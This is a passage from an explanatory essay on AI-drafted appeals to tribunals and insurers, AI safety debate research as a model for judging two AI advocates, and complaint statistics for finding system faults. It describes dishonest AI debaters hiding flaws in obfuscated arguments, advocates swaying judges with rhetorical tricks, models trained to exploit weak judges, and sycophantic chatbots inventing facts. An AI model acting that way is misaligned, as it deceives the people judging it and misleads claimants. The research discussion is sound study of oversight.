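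Using AI may have weakened the complaints that look AI-written, or it may have led people to file weak cases they would once have dropped. We can't separate these effects using the filings. A test of writing style also detects raw AI output but misses edited output, so complaints from careful users may be counted as human-written.

The evidence is more favourable for complaints to banks. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) cites observational and experimental work by Sang and Bae on complaints drafted with ChatGPT, which differ measurably in language from other complaints and appear to do better. A bank deciding whether a small refund is worth an argument is much easier to persuade than a federal judge.

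### Seventy per cent more work in three years

The best-documented effect on bodies that receive appeals is the rise in applications to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. Most of its individual cases are challenges to dismissals, so the contested decision is usually a human employer's, but the applications arrive in the same way. The Commission received a little over 30,000 applications a year until about 2023, then 40,190 and 44,075 in the next two financial years, as Dynamic Business reported. It had received 44,039 in the first ten months of the following year, to the end of April 2026, according to its *General Manager statement* (2026). At that pace, the full-year total would be about 52,800, about 70 per cent above the old level.

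The Commission's president, Justice Adam Hatcher, considers AI the main cause and has called this "the only reasonable inference", according to iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*. When Hatcher tried ChatGPT himself, it produced a largely invented story of a dismissal and suggested compensation of $15,000 to $40,000, all in under ten minutes.

Research ordered by the Fair Work Commission found that about 40 per cent of surveyed applicants had used generative AI. *Fair Work Commission responds to surge in AI-generated claims*, by the law firm Hall & Wilcox, reports that Commission members thought they saw it in 50 to 75 per cent of cases. The true figure could lie anywhere in between, because members judge by style and applicants may be reluctant to admit using AI.

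Widespread use of AI doesn't prove that these people would otherwise not have filed, and the general manager also points to budget constraints and more applicants without representation. But the labour market does not explain the rise, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Beware of using AI when preparing FWC cases* (2026), and the research suggests how AI could. AI steers people who don't qualify for an unfair dismissal claim towards a "general protections" claim, which concerns dismissal for a prohibited reason. It also removes the paperwork and worry that used to make some people give up, and it raises users' expectations because it tends to agree with them. One employer reported nearly ten times as many contested dismissals as in early 2024.

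According to HFW's *Is ChatGPT the new paid agent*, the Commission now often holds conciliation meetings of about an hour that focus on settlement and hardly touch the merits. That is sensible for a body with too many files, and in general protections cases it cannot impose a decision at this stage anyway. But a worker with a strong claim and one with an invented claim may get similar offers, because the employer is paying to avoid the cost of fighting the claim.

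In Britain the link to AI is less certain. Employment tribunal claims rose 39 per cent in a year, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*. About 70,000 individual claims were open at the end of June 2026, but the tribunals had also closed 6 per cent fewer cases (Young, 2026, *Employment tribunal backlog hits record 70,000 single claims*). Tribunal judges call their evidence on AI anecdotal, according to EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026).

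New guidance in UK employment tribunals stresses how hard it should be to get interim relief, Dino (2026) reported in *UK employment tribunals tighten interim relief rules amid AI-driven surge in claims*. Interim relief can keep a dismissed worker's pay going until the hearing, much like the provisional payment Tully would need. A surge in appeals can therefore cause people to lose the remedies that protect them while they wait.

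### Invented sources and automatic answers

Australian companies have spent hundreds of thousands of dollars defending claims that were speculative or relied on things an AI tool had made up, according to Hall & Wilcox. Invented law is easier to detect than invented facts. Someone can look up a citation and find that the case doesn't exist, though each search delays honest applicants. It takes longer to discover that a real case doesn't support the argument. An invented fact may be impossible to catch. If a chatbot adds to Tully's letter that she fell twice in March, and she doesn't notice, the reviewer has no record to check it against.

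AI can also help people win. Dynamic Business' *AI helped a worker win a landmark case* describes one such victory, as well as the case of another worker who ended up $1,230 out of pocket.

Operators have begun to automate their side too. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) describes a growing use of AI at various stages of claims review. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025) proposes models that would predict whether an appeal deserves to succeed, so that regulators could take the most promising ones first. It also remarks that some reviewers barely consider the letters, so generic or inaccurate ones do no harm, though if that is right, excellent letters don't help with those reviewers either.

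When software reads the appeal, wording matters in new ways. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) studies AI models that decide complaints to banks. The worry is that complaints with the same facts could get different remedies. In one step, a model rates how clearly a complaint alleges a specific error by the bank, and is told not to judge whether the complaint is justified. A drafting tool could raise that rating from low to high without changing the facts.

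According to APS AI Tracker's *Fair Work Commission*, the Fair Work Commission has ruled out generative AI for its decisions but uses it for administrative work. If both sides use AI to draft their cases, any human decision-maker will face two polished arguments, which may or may not help them decide.

### What the reviewer gains and loses

An appeal tool changes who appeals. In the earlier example, 30 of 1,000 refusals are wrong, and reviewers err in 15 per cent of cases. Without a tool, 60 per cent of people who were wrongly refused appeal, as do 5 per cent of those who were rightly refused. Suppose a tool that encourages every appeal raises these rates to 90 and 30 per cent, while a tool that warns users when their case is weak raises only the rate among the wrongly refused.

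| Tool | Justified appeals | Unjustified appeals | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | about 48 | 22 |
| Agrees with everybody | 27 | 291 | 51 |
| Discourages weak cases | 27 | about 48 | 14 |

The agreeable tool leaves more wrong decisions than if nobody had appealed. It also gives reviewers nearly five times as many appeals to read. The percentages are invented, but the Commission's research suggests that today's chatbots tend to be agreeable.

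A drafting tool also changes how much a reviewer can learn from a letter. Suppose the reviewer finds 70 per cent of the justified letters convincing and 20 per cent of the others. Without a tool, a convincing letter has a 56 per cent chance of being justified and an unconvincing one only 12 per cent, so the quality of the writing is a rough but useful clue. If software makes every letter equally convincing, the chance is 27 per cent for all of them. A reviewer who still granted every convincing appeal would correct all 18 wrong refusals but also make about 48 wrong grants.

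Losing that clue has some benefit, because good writing depends on education as well as on having a good case. The five or so people in this example who deserved the allowance but wrote poor letters would now get a fair reading. But the reviewer has to replace the clue with something better, which means checking facts.

A better-argued appeal helps when it points to something the reviewer can check, such as an overlooked clause that lowers Tully's threshold to 40. If she has no new fact and disputes the estimate of 41, a tool can still write ten fluent pages on arthritis and independence. The authority would no longer have all the expertise on its side, but the reviewer would be no better at judging need and could be swayed by whichever document came last.

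A tool could help Tully most before drafting begins. The assessor never asked who helps her in the morning. Software that prompted her for this information, and then suggested a short statement from her daughter, would supply what the file lacks. A service that works only from the refusal letter and her own account might never find this evidence, because she tells people she manages.

### Proposals

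One proposal is to pay for the tools with public money. Triage Cancer, an American charity, already offers Counterforce's software free in its *Triage Health Appeals Navigator*, and the research for the Fair Work Commission suggests that the Commission consider a tool of its own. A public tool could be designed to tell people when their case is weak, since it would earn nothing per letter. But a tribunal with a backlog benefits whenever its tool discourages someone from applying, so an independent advice body would be a better owner.

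Structured forms collect facts and leave less room for eloquence. About 73 per cent of dismissal applications already reach the Commission through its online portal, and it wants to raise that to close to 99 per cent. McNamara (2026), in *AI, admin, and accessibility*, describes the move online as partly a response to AI applications. A chatbot can fill in a form too, but a box labelled "Who helped you wash this morning?" leaves it little to embellish. However, a form collects only what its designer thought to ask, which was Tully's problem in the first place. A form therefore needs an open question at the end, and a telephone number for people who won't use a portal.

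With access to the operator's model, a drafting tool could test how other facts would have changed the result, which Huang and Grote want people to be able to ask a case worker. But software could test 1,000 versions of Tully's form overnight, making the system much easier to game, a risk that Huang and Grote acknowledge. The authority could limit the damage by keeping a log of the changes it runs and running only those for which the applicant has evidence, which would still have been enough for Tully.

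Disclosure is the only one of these that has become binding. Since 20 October 2026, anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a document for the Fair Work Commission has had to declare it and have a person verify the facts and sources, according to *Fair Work Commission AI disclosure rules now in force for employers* (Campbell, 2026). Another AI tool can't do this check. Witness statements must rest on the witness's own knowledge and words, according to the Commission's *Use of AI in Commission cases* (2026). The Commission may disregard documents that break the rules, dismiss the case or order the applicant to pay costs.

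Reviewers will probably learn little from the declaration once most applicants make it, and the Commission has promised that it won't affect how a document is assessed. The duty to verify is more useful, though it is hard on people without lawyers, who must confirm that a judgment supports their argument or risk having to pay the other side. Hall & Wilcox add that the rules apply once somebody is preparing a document, whereas AI has its greatest effect earlier, when people decide whether to claim at all.

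The rules bind employers as well as workers. If Tully's authority had to meet the same standard, it could let software write its reply to her appeal, but an official would have to check the facts in it, including the claim that she washes and dresses without help.

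## Can a human judge decide between two AI advocates?

When software writes both Tully's appeal and the authority's reply, the reviewer has to choose between two AI advocates. AI safety researchers have studied a more organised version of this situation, called debate, since 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers before a judge who knows less than either of them, and the judge picks one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to mark directly. The method was not designed for appeals, and a system trained this way could answer questions without debating. But a reviewer who hears an appeal against a more capable system has much the same problem as a person training one.

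### Why a weaker judge might pick the right side

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues illustrate it with a game in which two debaters see a photograph of a cat and the judge does not. The honest debater points to a small rectangle and says that the cat's green eye is at its centre. The other debater, who has to argue that the animal is a dog, says that the green thing is a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that grass would also make the top or bottom of the rectangle green. A liar has to invent an answer that fits everything around the disputed spot, and the honest debater can reveal one pixel to the judge at the end. Irving and colleagues played the game informally and found lying extremely difficult, but they regard the general claim as something to test in each setting.

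"AI Safety via Debate" reports one formal experiment, in which the judge was a small image classifier that had to name a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4 per cent of the time. When two programs took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, its accuracy rose to 88.9 per cent.

The theoretical case for two advocates comes from the study of how hard problems are for computers. Suppose the judge can do only quick checks, whose time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, the judge can answer only the questions that such a check settles, a class called P. With one capable adviser, the judge can answer any question whose solution is quick to check, even if it is hard to find, such as the factors of 8,633. This larger group is called NP. With two opposing advisers who argue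 perfectly and get more turns on longer questions, the judge can answer every question that a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. That class, PSPACE, contains NP and is thought to be much larger.

In symbols, let q be the question and let H be 1 if the judge ends up answering yes. A single adviser wins by finding a statement x that convinces the judge:

∃x H(q, x) = 1

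An adviser with an opponent needs a statement x that still convinces the judge after every possible reply y:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

With n turns, the two quantifiers alternate:

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) = 1

Every question in PSPACE can be written in this alternating form, with n growing as a fixed power of the question's length, so perfect debaters would lead the judge to the right answer. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes a mistake on a quick check. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect real systems to answer every question in PSPACE.

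### Ten rounds for 1,024 steps

Suppose the authority's system goes through 1,024 entries in Tully's file, adding or subtracting points for each, and reaches a total of 41. A judge who spent 20 seconds on each entry would need almost six hours to check them all. Instead, one AI advocate defends that total, and another argues for Tully that the right total is 55.

The authority's advocate first has to state the running total after entry 512, say 20 points. If Tully's advocate agrees, the dispute must be about the second half. If it puts the total at 34, the dispute is about the first half. They keep halving the disputed part of the 1,024 entries in this way until one is left, which takes ten rounds. A million entries would take 20 rounds. The judge only has to compare the one remaining entry, where the assessor ticked "washes and dresses without help", with the daughter's statement.

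Halving always finds a disputed entry because the advocates agree that the total starts at zero and disagree about the final total, so their agreement must end at some entry. But Tully's advocate has to know the right running total at every halfway point, and the steps have to combine in a simple way. Irving and colleagues are confident about addition but unsure about evidence that people weigh together informally, as a doctor might.

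Small risks that add up over time cause another difficulty. Suppose Tully has a 5 per cent chance of falling in any one week, and the authority's advocate argues that she will go the next 26 weeks without a fall. A judge who looks at a single week will find it quite plausible that she doesn't fall, but her chance of getting through all 26 weeks is only about 26 per cent.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

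*Debate update* (2020) describes what happened when people debated physics questions under rules like these. Barnes and Christiano had fixed several problems, such as evasive answers, but could not fix one they call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could build a long argument for a wrong answer in which almost every step was right, and neither debater could tell which step was wrong.

To make an obfuscated argument, a debater picks a claim that would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true anyway. The debater assumes the claim is true and uses it to support the wrong answer, then does the same with many other claims. Some of them will be false, but the debater doesn't know which, so the flaw would stay hidden even if the debater were fully honest about each step.

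Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses a very large number that mathematicians can prove is not prime but whose factors nobody knows. A dishonest debater claims that it has no factor below some number X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably identify the false one could also factor the number. They do not think this example would fool anyone for long because, unlike in the physics arguments, the honest debater could expose the trick by explaining that proving a number composite is much easier than factoring it.

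In Tully's case, the authority's advocate might offer 1,024 small inferences about her health that together imply she can manage. One of them is wrong. Tully's advocate might be sure from thousands of similar cases that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the wrong inference. If it repeatedly chose half of the remaining inferences at random to dispute, it would reach the wrong one on average once in 1,024 attempts. The judge would almost always check a sound inference and uphold the refusal.

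Judges cannot simply distrust long arguments, because a correct refusal may need a long argument too. Tully's advocate could then insist that that argument contained a flaw somewhere. Even a judge who is 99.9 per cent sure of each of 1,024 independent steps should think the whole argument only 36 per cent likely to be sound.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed rules under which an honest debater with limited computing power can beat a dishonest one with far more. The debaters then have to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge, whereas the main attraction of halving is that nobody has to write it all down.

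In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) instead change which debater has to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, breaks the claim into parts. The other, the estimator, only gives the probability that each part is true. The prover must then pick a part and say whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat this process on that part until they reach a claim the judge can check, and the prover gains or loses points according to how far off the estimate was.

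Suppose the prover offers four parts, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator gives each a 75 per cent chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random and calls the estimate too low, it gains a quarter of a point three times out of four and loses three quarters of a point otherwise. Its average gain is zero, so it no longer benefits from hiding a flaw.

An honest prover needs an argument that can survive small doubts. A prover without one loses even when the conclusion is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability and measure it with a number, ρ. If each part of an argument has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most ρ × ε, so a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. In their example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Critics would have to discredit a quarter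 of those favourable studies to overturn the majority, which gives ρ = 4. An argument with 1,024 steps that must all be right has ρ = 1,024, so a doubt of one in a thousand about each step could be enough to defeat it.

The result is a theorem about idealised debaters, and in July 2026 Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a version that corrects an error in the original definition of stability. The number of parts in each round also has to stay small, because the computation the estimator needs includes a factor of 2³ᵠ for q parts, which is about 4,000 for four parts and 17 million for eight.

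### Judges in experiments

To test debate on people, researchers need questions with known answers and advocates who know more than the judge. Irving and colleagues suggested giving the advocates information that the judge lacks, as a stand-in for greater intelligence. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) did this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, using science fiction stories. Two people who had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge could not read the story and saw only their arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine.

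The study compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and that answer is wrong half the time. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after debates and 74 per cent after consultancies, although the debaters revealed on average only 3.5 per cent of the story. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40 per cent of the time.

With GPT-4 in place of the human advocates, judges chose the right answer about as often after debate (78 per cent) as after consultancy (80 per cent). GPT-4 quoted little useful evidence and was poor at defending wrong answers. Current systems argue far better, so an appeal decided on one AI system's advice is probably riskier now than those consultancies were. When judges got human debates wrong, the honest debater had often left out important evidence. In a third of these cases, the judge had also ended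 the debate too early to hear a reply.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues also hid the source text from judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), but used language models as debaters. Debate helped both humans and weaker models acting as judges, and making the debaters more persuasive could increase the benefit. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tested debate without a hidden text. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate in that setting offered little over letting the judge answer directly and sometimes made weak judges worse.

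A hidden text makes the judge's task easier in two ways. The judge starts with no opinion, so every relevant quotation is new information, and a genuine quotation settles what the text says. Tully's appeal has both advantages when the dispute is about what the file contains, but neither when both sides accept the file and disagree about the score.

Two later studies chose subjects on which judges might already hold false beliefs. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views of the disease and half were sceptical. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after debates between two copies of GPT-4o, and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent after consultancy.

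When judges started with the right answer and a consultant argued against it, only 49.3 per cent were still right at the end. The advantage of debate was clearest among people with mainstream views. Among sceptics, the advantage was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues used obscure scientific and technical subjects and selected participants so that about half began with a false general belief about the subject. The advocates were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Among people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In the consultancy group it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change well within chance. The study split 507 participants across five conditions, and the percentages for the debate group imply that it had only 92 people. That is enough to show that debate improved on their first answers, but too few to show that their final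 answers were better than a coin toss.

When Carro and colleagues pooled the judges into groups and weighted each vote by the voter's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. The figure is rough because it comes from a reanalysis of 72 group decisions. Letting people discuss the case after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it.

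An operator with thousands of appeals would want AI judges, but their results were mixed. After reading debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though that fall could be due to chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72 to 48 per cent. In panels made up of copies of one model, judges in the minority were more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one. Panels of different models did not have this problem.

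Skilled advocates can also exploit judges' habits. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick such as jargon, padding or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. The researchers had kept only tricks that swayed at least one AI judge, so an average advocate might have less effect, though one trained to win might have more.

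Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, and each kept the same speaking order throughout, so differences between the stories may explain some of this gap. Judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the others.

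### An appeal with two advocates

If the law required Tully's authority to offer such an appeal, run by an independent tribunal, the tribunal's most important choice would be who supplies the advocates. If each side brought its own, the authority could train a strong model on thousands of past appeals while Tully used a free chatbot. Irving and colleagues warn that a much stronger advocate may tell lies that its opponent cannot refute, and they avoid this by using the same model on both sides. The tribunal should therefore provide two copies of one model, paid for by the authority through a fixed fee per appeal. The fee would give the authority a reason to avoid doubtful refusals, but also a reason to make appealing harder.

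The advocates should not be copies of the system that scored Tully, because two advocates that share its mistake won't argue about it. The tribunal should also choose the model by how often judges reach the right verdict when it argues test cases, since a model may win through persuasion alone. Carro and colleagues mention an experiment in which training models to debate before a weaker AI judge improved their mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge.

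Both advocates would need the whole file, the regulations, the assessors' manual and the scoring system's documentation. They should be able to rerun the system with changed facts. Software would check their quotations against the originals, as in the story experiment, and the judges could open any document an advocate quoted.

This would still leave out the help Tully gets from her daughter, which the file does not mention. Irving and colleagues observe that a debate about how a coin landed is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. A caseworker would therefore have to interview both Tully and her daughter before the debate and add their statements to the record.

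The authority should carry the burden of proof. Its advocate would be what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the prover, and Tully's would only have to say how doubtful each part of the argument was. If the authority could defend the refusal only with a long chain of steps that all had to hold, Tully would win. Some correct refusals would fail this test, including those that rest on hundreds of small details. That seems acceptable for a care allowance, but the tribunal might reasonably ask less of an operator that suspends accounts for suspected fraud.

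The authority's advocate should also have to defend the reasons in the refusal letter. In the experiment with handwritten digits, the judge's accuracy dropped from 88.9 to 74.4 per cent when the dishonest side did not have to commit to its answer in advance. An authority that could change its reasons during an appeal would have the same advantage.

Four judges could read each debate, two with the authority's advocate speaking first and two with Tully's. They would vote without discussion and state their confidence, and a tie would go to Tully because of the burden of proof. The sessions in the COVID-19 study took about 11 minutes each. At that speed, four judges would spend a combined 44 minutes per appeal, and an operator with 10,000 appeals a day would need about 917 judges, compared with 625 reviewers if one person spent half an hour on each appeal. Real files would probably take longer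 to judge than a single claim about a virus.

### How this differs from a trial

An adversarial trial also asks someone without expertise to choose between expert accounts, and it relies on each side to expose the other's mistakes. But lawyers argue for whoever hires them, whereas Irving and colleagues let each debater choose its answer, so both could argue for the same one. If both advocates concluded that Tully should get the allowance, the tribunal could grant it that afternoon, but if both concluded that she should not, nobody would be arguing for her.

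The tribunal could let the authority's advocate concede but require Tully's advocate to keep arguing unless she agrees to stop. This would give up part of the original idea, since her advocate would sometimes have to defend a weak case. The experiments with people support this rule, though, because they assigned each debater a side.

Irving and colleagues also want a debater to lose if the opponent exposes a flaw in any one of its arguments. The rule stops a dishonest debater from overwhelming the judge with claims. But it would be harsh on Tully, who might have a strong point about the ticked box and a weak one about her medication. A court would let her win on the first even if she lost on the second. The rule should apply to the authority, which needs every step of its argument to hold, but not to an appellant who needs only one good ground.

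Witnesses in a trial can add facts, answer questions and be punished for lying. An AI advocate faces no comparable punishment, so judges need another way to test its statements. Barnes and Christiano describe a method that no court could use with human witnesses. The tribunal saves a copy of the advocate when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later question that copy, which does not know how the debate has gone since. If the advocate makes a vague statement and later chooses a convenient meaning for it, the copy will probably contradict it. Judges could use this method to learn exactly what the authority's advocate meant by "independent".

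### What carries over to real appeals

In the earlier example, the authority wrongly refuses 30 people, and about 27 per cent of the appeals are justified. Judges who are equally accurate on justified and unjustified appeals would reduce the number of wrong decisions only if they were right more than about 73 per cent of the time.

| Judges' accuracy after debate | Source | Wrong decisions after appeals (30 before) |
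|---|---|---|
| 84% | Michael and colleagues, hidden stories | 23 |
| 70% | Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 claims | 32 |
| 65% | Carro and colleagues, weighted votes | 35 |
| 58% | Carro and colleagues, single judges | 40 |

Only the judges who had the stories hidden from them would have helped. The comparison is unfair to debate in some respects, since the claims were outside the judges' knowledge and a care tribunal would employ people who know about care. Real judges would also know that most appeals fail, whereas half of the test answers were right. But the table assumes even-handed judges, and a burden of proof in Tully's favour would lead to more appeals being wrongly granted.

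The tribunal could act only on confident verdicts and send the rest to an ordinary review. In Carro and colleagues' study, judges rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 in only about 28 per cent of verdicts, and those verdicts were right 75 per cent of the time, barely above the threshold. In the story experiment, judges who were at least 95 per cent confident were right 88 per cent of the time.

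Judges' mistakes also become more serious when one side can learn from them. An ordinary reviewer who likes long letters will make some errors in both directions. An advocate that has argued 10,000 appeals before the same tribunal could learn that the judges like them, and the resulting errors would all favour its side. Using the same model for both sides limits the damage, because Tully's advocate could use the same trick, but the verdict would then depend less on the facts. Changing judges often and asking them to name the document that decided the case would probably help, though nobody has tested these measures in appeals.

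A tribunal could test its judges with planted errors or with predictions that can be checked later, but there is no such check for estimates such as Tully's 41 points, or for the choice between Tully and her neighbour when only one allowance is left. Michael and colleagues note that when a question is ambiguous, the right answer depends on the judge's values and purposes, and that an advocate might persuade the judge to accept a misleading framing. One advocate could describe need as the risk of injury and the other as the loss of a decent morning routine. A judge who chose between these descriptions would be making policy, and skill at spotting lies would not help.

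## Can complaints reveal errors that reviewers miss?

A judge who hears two AI advocates still sees one file at a time, and some errors are obvious only across many files. Complaints can help to find them, because people know things about their own lives that no file contains. Tully needs no technical skill to report that she doesn't dress without help, and her report would be just as accurate if the system were far better at estimating need.

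One complaint can correct Tully's own refusal, but it can't show that the system underestimates everybody who lives alone. A few dozen complaints from similar people might show this, and Tully would need that evidence in a court that presumed the estimate was reasonable.

### Appeals against American health insurers

The best figures on how often people challenge refusals and win come from American health insurance. More than half of the people on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, have a private Medicare Advantage plan. These plans often require the insurer's approval before a treatment. In 2024 the insurers decided 52.8 million requests for approval and refused 4.1 million of them in full or in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per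 cent of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of the appealed refusals.

In 2025 the largest Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67 per cent of the refusals that people appealed, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). This is lower than earlier figures, but it doesn't show that insurers have become stricter, because the 2025 figures cover only the largest companies and leave out urgent requests.

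The rates also depend on the treatment. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), found that patients and doctors appealed 18 per cent of refused requests for skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after a hospital stay. The 19 insurers studied reversed almost all of the refusals that were appealed. The reversal rate was much lower for long-term care hospitals, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* gives the refusal rate for these hospitals.

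| Decisions | Refused | Appealed refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all requests, 2024 | 7.7% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, nursing facilities, June 2024 | 12% | 95% |
| Medicare Advantage, long-term care hospitals, June 2024 | 65% | 36% |
| Medicare Advantage, largest insurers, 2025 | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, largest insurers, 2025 | 14% | 47% |
| HealthCare.gov plans, largest insurers, 2025 | 18% | 43% |
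| HealthCare.gov plans, claims after treatment, 2024 | 19% | 34% |

People rarely appeal when an insurer refuses a claim for treatment they have already had. KFF counted 262,982 appeals for about 85 million refused claims under HealthCare.gov plans, or 0.3 per cent. Insurers use both staff and software to make these decisions, and the figures don't separate the two.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

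Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 80.7 per cent of appealed refusals in 2024, but this is not the error rate for all refusals. They reversed about 380,000 of 4.1 million refusals, or 9 per cent. Assuming they decided every appeal correctly, the share of all refusals that were wrong is between 9 per cent, if every unappealed refusal was right, and 98 per cent, if every unappealed refusal was wrong. The true figure is probably well above 9 per cent, since 9 per cent would mean that everybody with a good case had appealed.

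People with good cases are more likely to appeal, and they may also send new information. KFF points out that the first request may have lacked a document needed to justify the treatment. An insurer that refuses an incomplete request and grants the complete one may have been right both times. Insurers also approved 48.7 million requests in full, and nobody appealed those decisions, so appeals could not show which approvals, if any, were wrong.

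A high reversal rate can also be partly due to a good appeal process. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in the other two programmes. According to KFF, the inspector general has suggested that this may lead insurers to examine appeals more carefully.

A very high overturn rate is a bad sign even when few people appeal. If people with weak cases were appealing refusals of nursing care, insurers would have upheld more than 5 per cent of those refusals. The patients who almost appealed probably had good cases too. The inspector general raised the same concern about refusals that nobody appealed.

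### Forty-seven complaints instead of twenty

Complaint counts are more useful for finding a fault than for estimating an error rate. Suppose Tully's care authority makes 100,000 decisions a year, and people normally complain about 1 per cent of them, or 1,000. Chance alone makes this total vary from year to year, with a standard deviation of √(100,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 31 complaints.

One district then starts using a new form, and the software reads some of its answers into the wrong fields. It wrongly refuses 300 of the district's 2,000 applicants. Ten per cent of those 300 people complain, which makes 30 complaints instead of the usual three. The authority's total rises from 1,000 to 1,027, an increase of less than one standard deviation, so nobody looking at the total would notice.

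In the district itself, the authority would expect 20 complaints, with a standard deviation of about 4.4. It gets 47, the 30 plus 17 from the remaining 1,700 people. That is about six standard deviations above the expected number, and chance would produce so many less than once in a million years. Reviewers could easily miss the fault even if they decided all 47 cases correctly, because each case might go to a different reviewer.

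An authority that checks many groups will get false alarms. If it sorted its complaints into 1,000 groups of this size and investigated any with 29 complaints or more, it would investigate about 30 groups by chance. The standard correction divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of groups. To keep the total risk at 5 per cent, the authority would investigate only groups with about 40 complaints or more, which would still include the district.

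In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025), Dai, Gradu and colleagues turned this idea into a test that runs continuously as reports arrive. It flags a group whose share of the reports is much larger than its share of the population. They tried it on COVID-19 vaccines, which can cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, mostly in young men. They fed reports from the American database of vaccine side effects into the test in the order they had arrived, sorted into 29 groups by age and sex. Depending on the settings, the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, between late February and late April 2021. The studies that confirmed the pattern came later. However, the researchers already knew which side effect to look for.

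A large excess of complaints rules out luck, but not a difference in how readily people complain. The district has 2 per cent of the applicants and 4.6 per cent of the complaints, or 2.3 times its share. A busy advice centre could produce that excess even if the system were not at fault. Dai, Gradu and colleagues therefore have to assume a limit on such differences. If no group reports harm more than 1.25 times as readily as the average, a group with 1.75 times its share of reports must suffer harm at least 1.4 times as often as average.

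Instead of relying on this assumption, the authority could phone 50 of the district's 2,000 applicants, picked at random whether or not they complained, to check the facts. If the fault is real, it should find seven or eight wrong refusals. If the advice centre explains the complaints, it should find far fewer.

### Families who came home through Dublin

A real case of this kind involves Child Benefit, which HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays to about 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad usually lose it, but some don't tell HMRC. In 2024 HMRC ran a pilot that compared claims with Home Office records of international travel, and in August 2025 it expanded the pilot. It opened 23,794 enquiries, stopped each family's payments immediately and asked for proof that they lived in the UK. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error*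 (2026) describes what went wrong.

Some people had flown out of Northern Ireland, come back through the Republic of Ireland and driven home across the land border, where nobody records crossings, so the Home Office had a record of their departure but not their return. HMRC had also dropped an early check on whether a claimant was still on a UK payroll, because it thought the check was too complicated for its temporary staff. Travellers to European countries got a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. More than 8,000 eligible claimants lost their payments without warning, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*.

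During October, more and more claimants phoned HMRC, journalists reported their stories, and members of parliament took up their cases. HMRC changed the process within two to four weeks of the problems emerging. It stopped opening enquiries, brought back a simpler payroll check and let people confirm their eligibility by phone. It also restarted some payments automatically, which by mid-November had helped about 40 per cent of the eligible claimants. Once an operator finds a fault, it can correct the cases of people who never complained.

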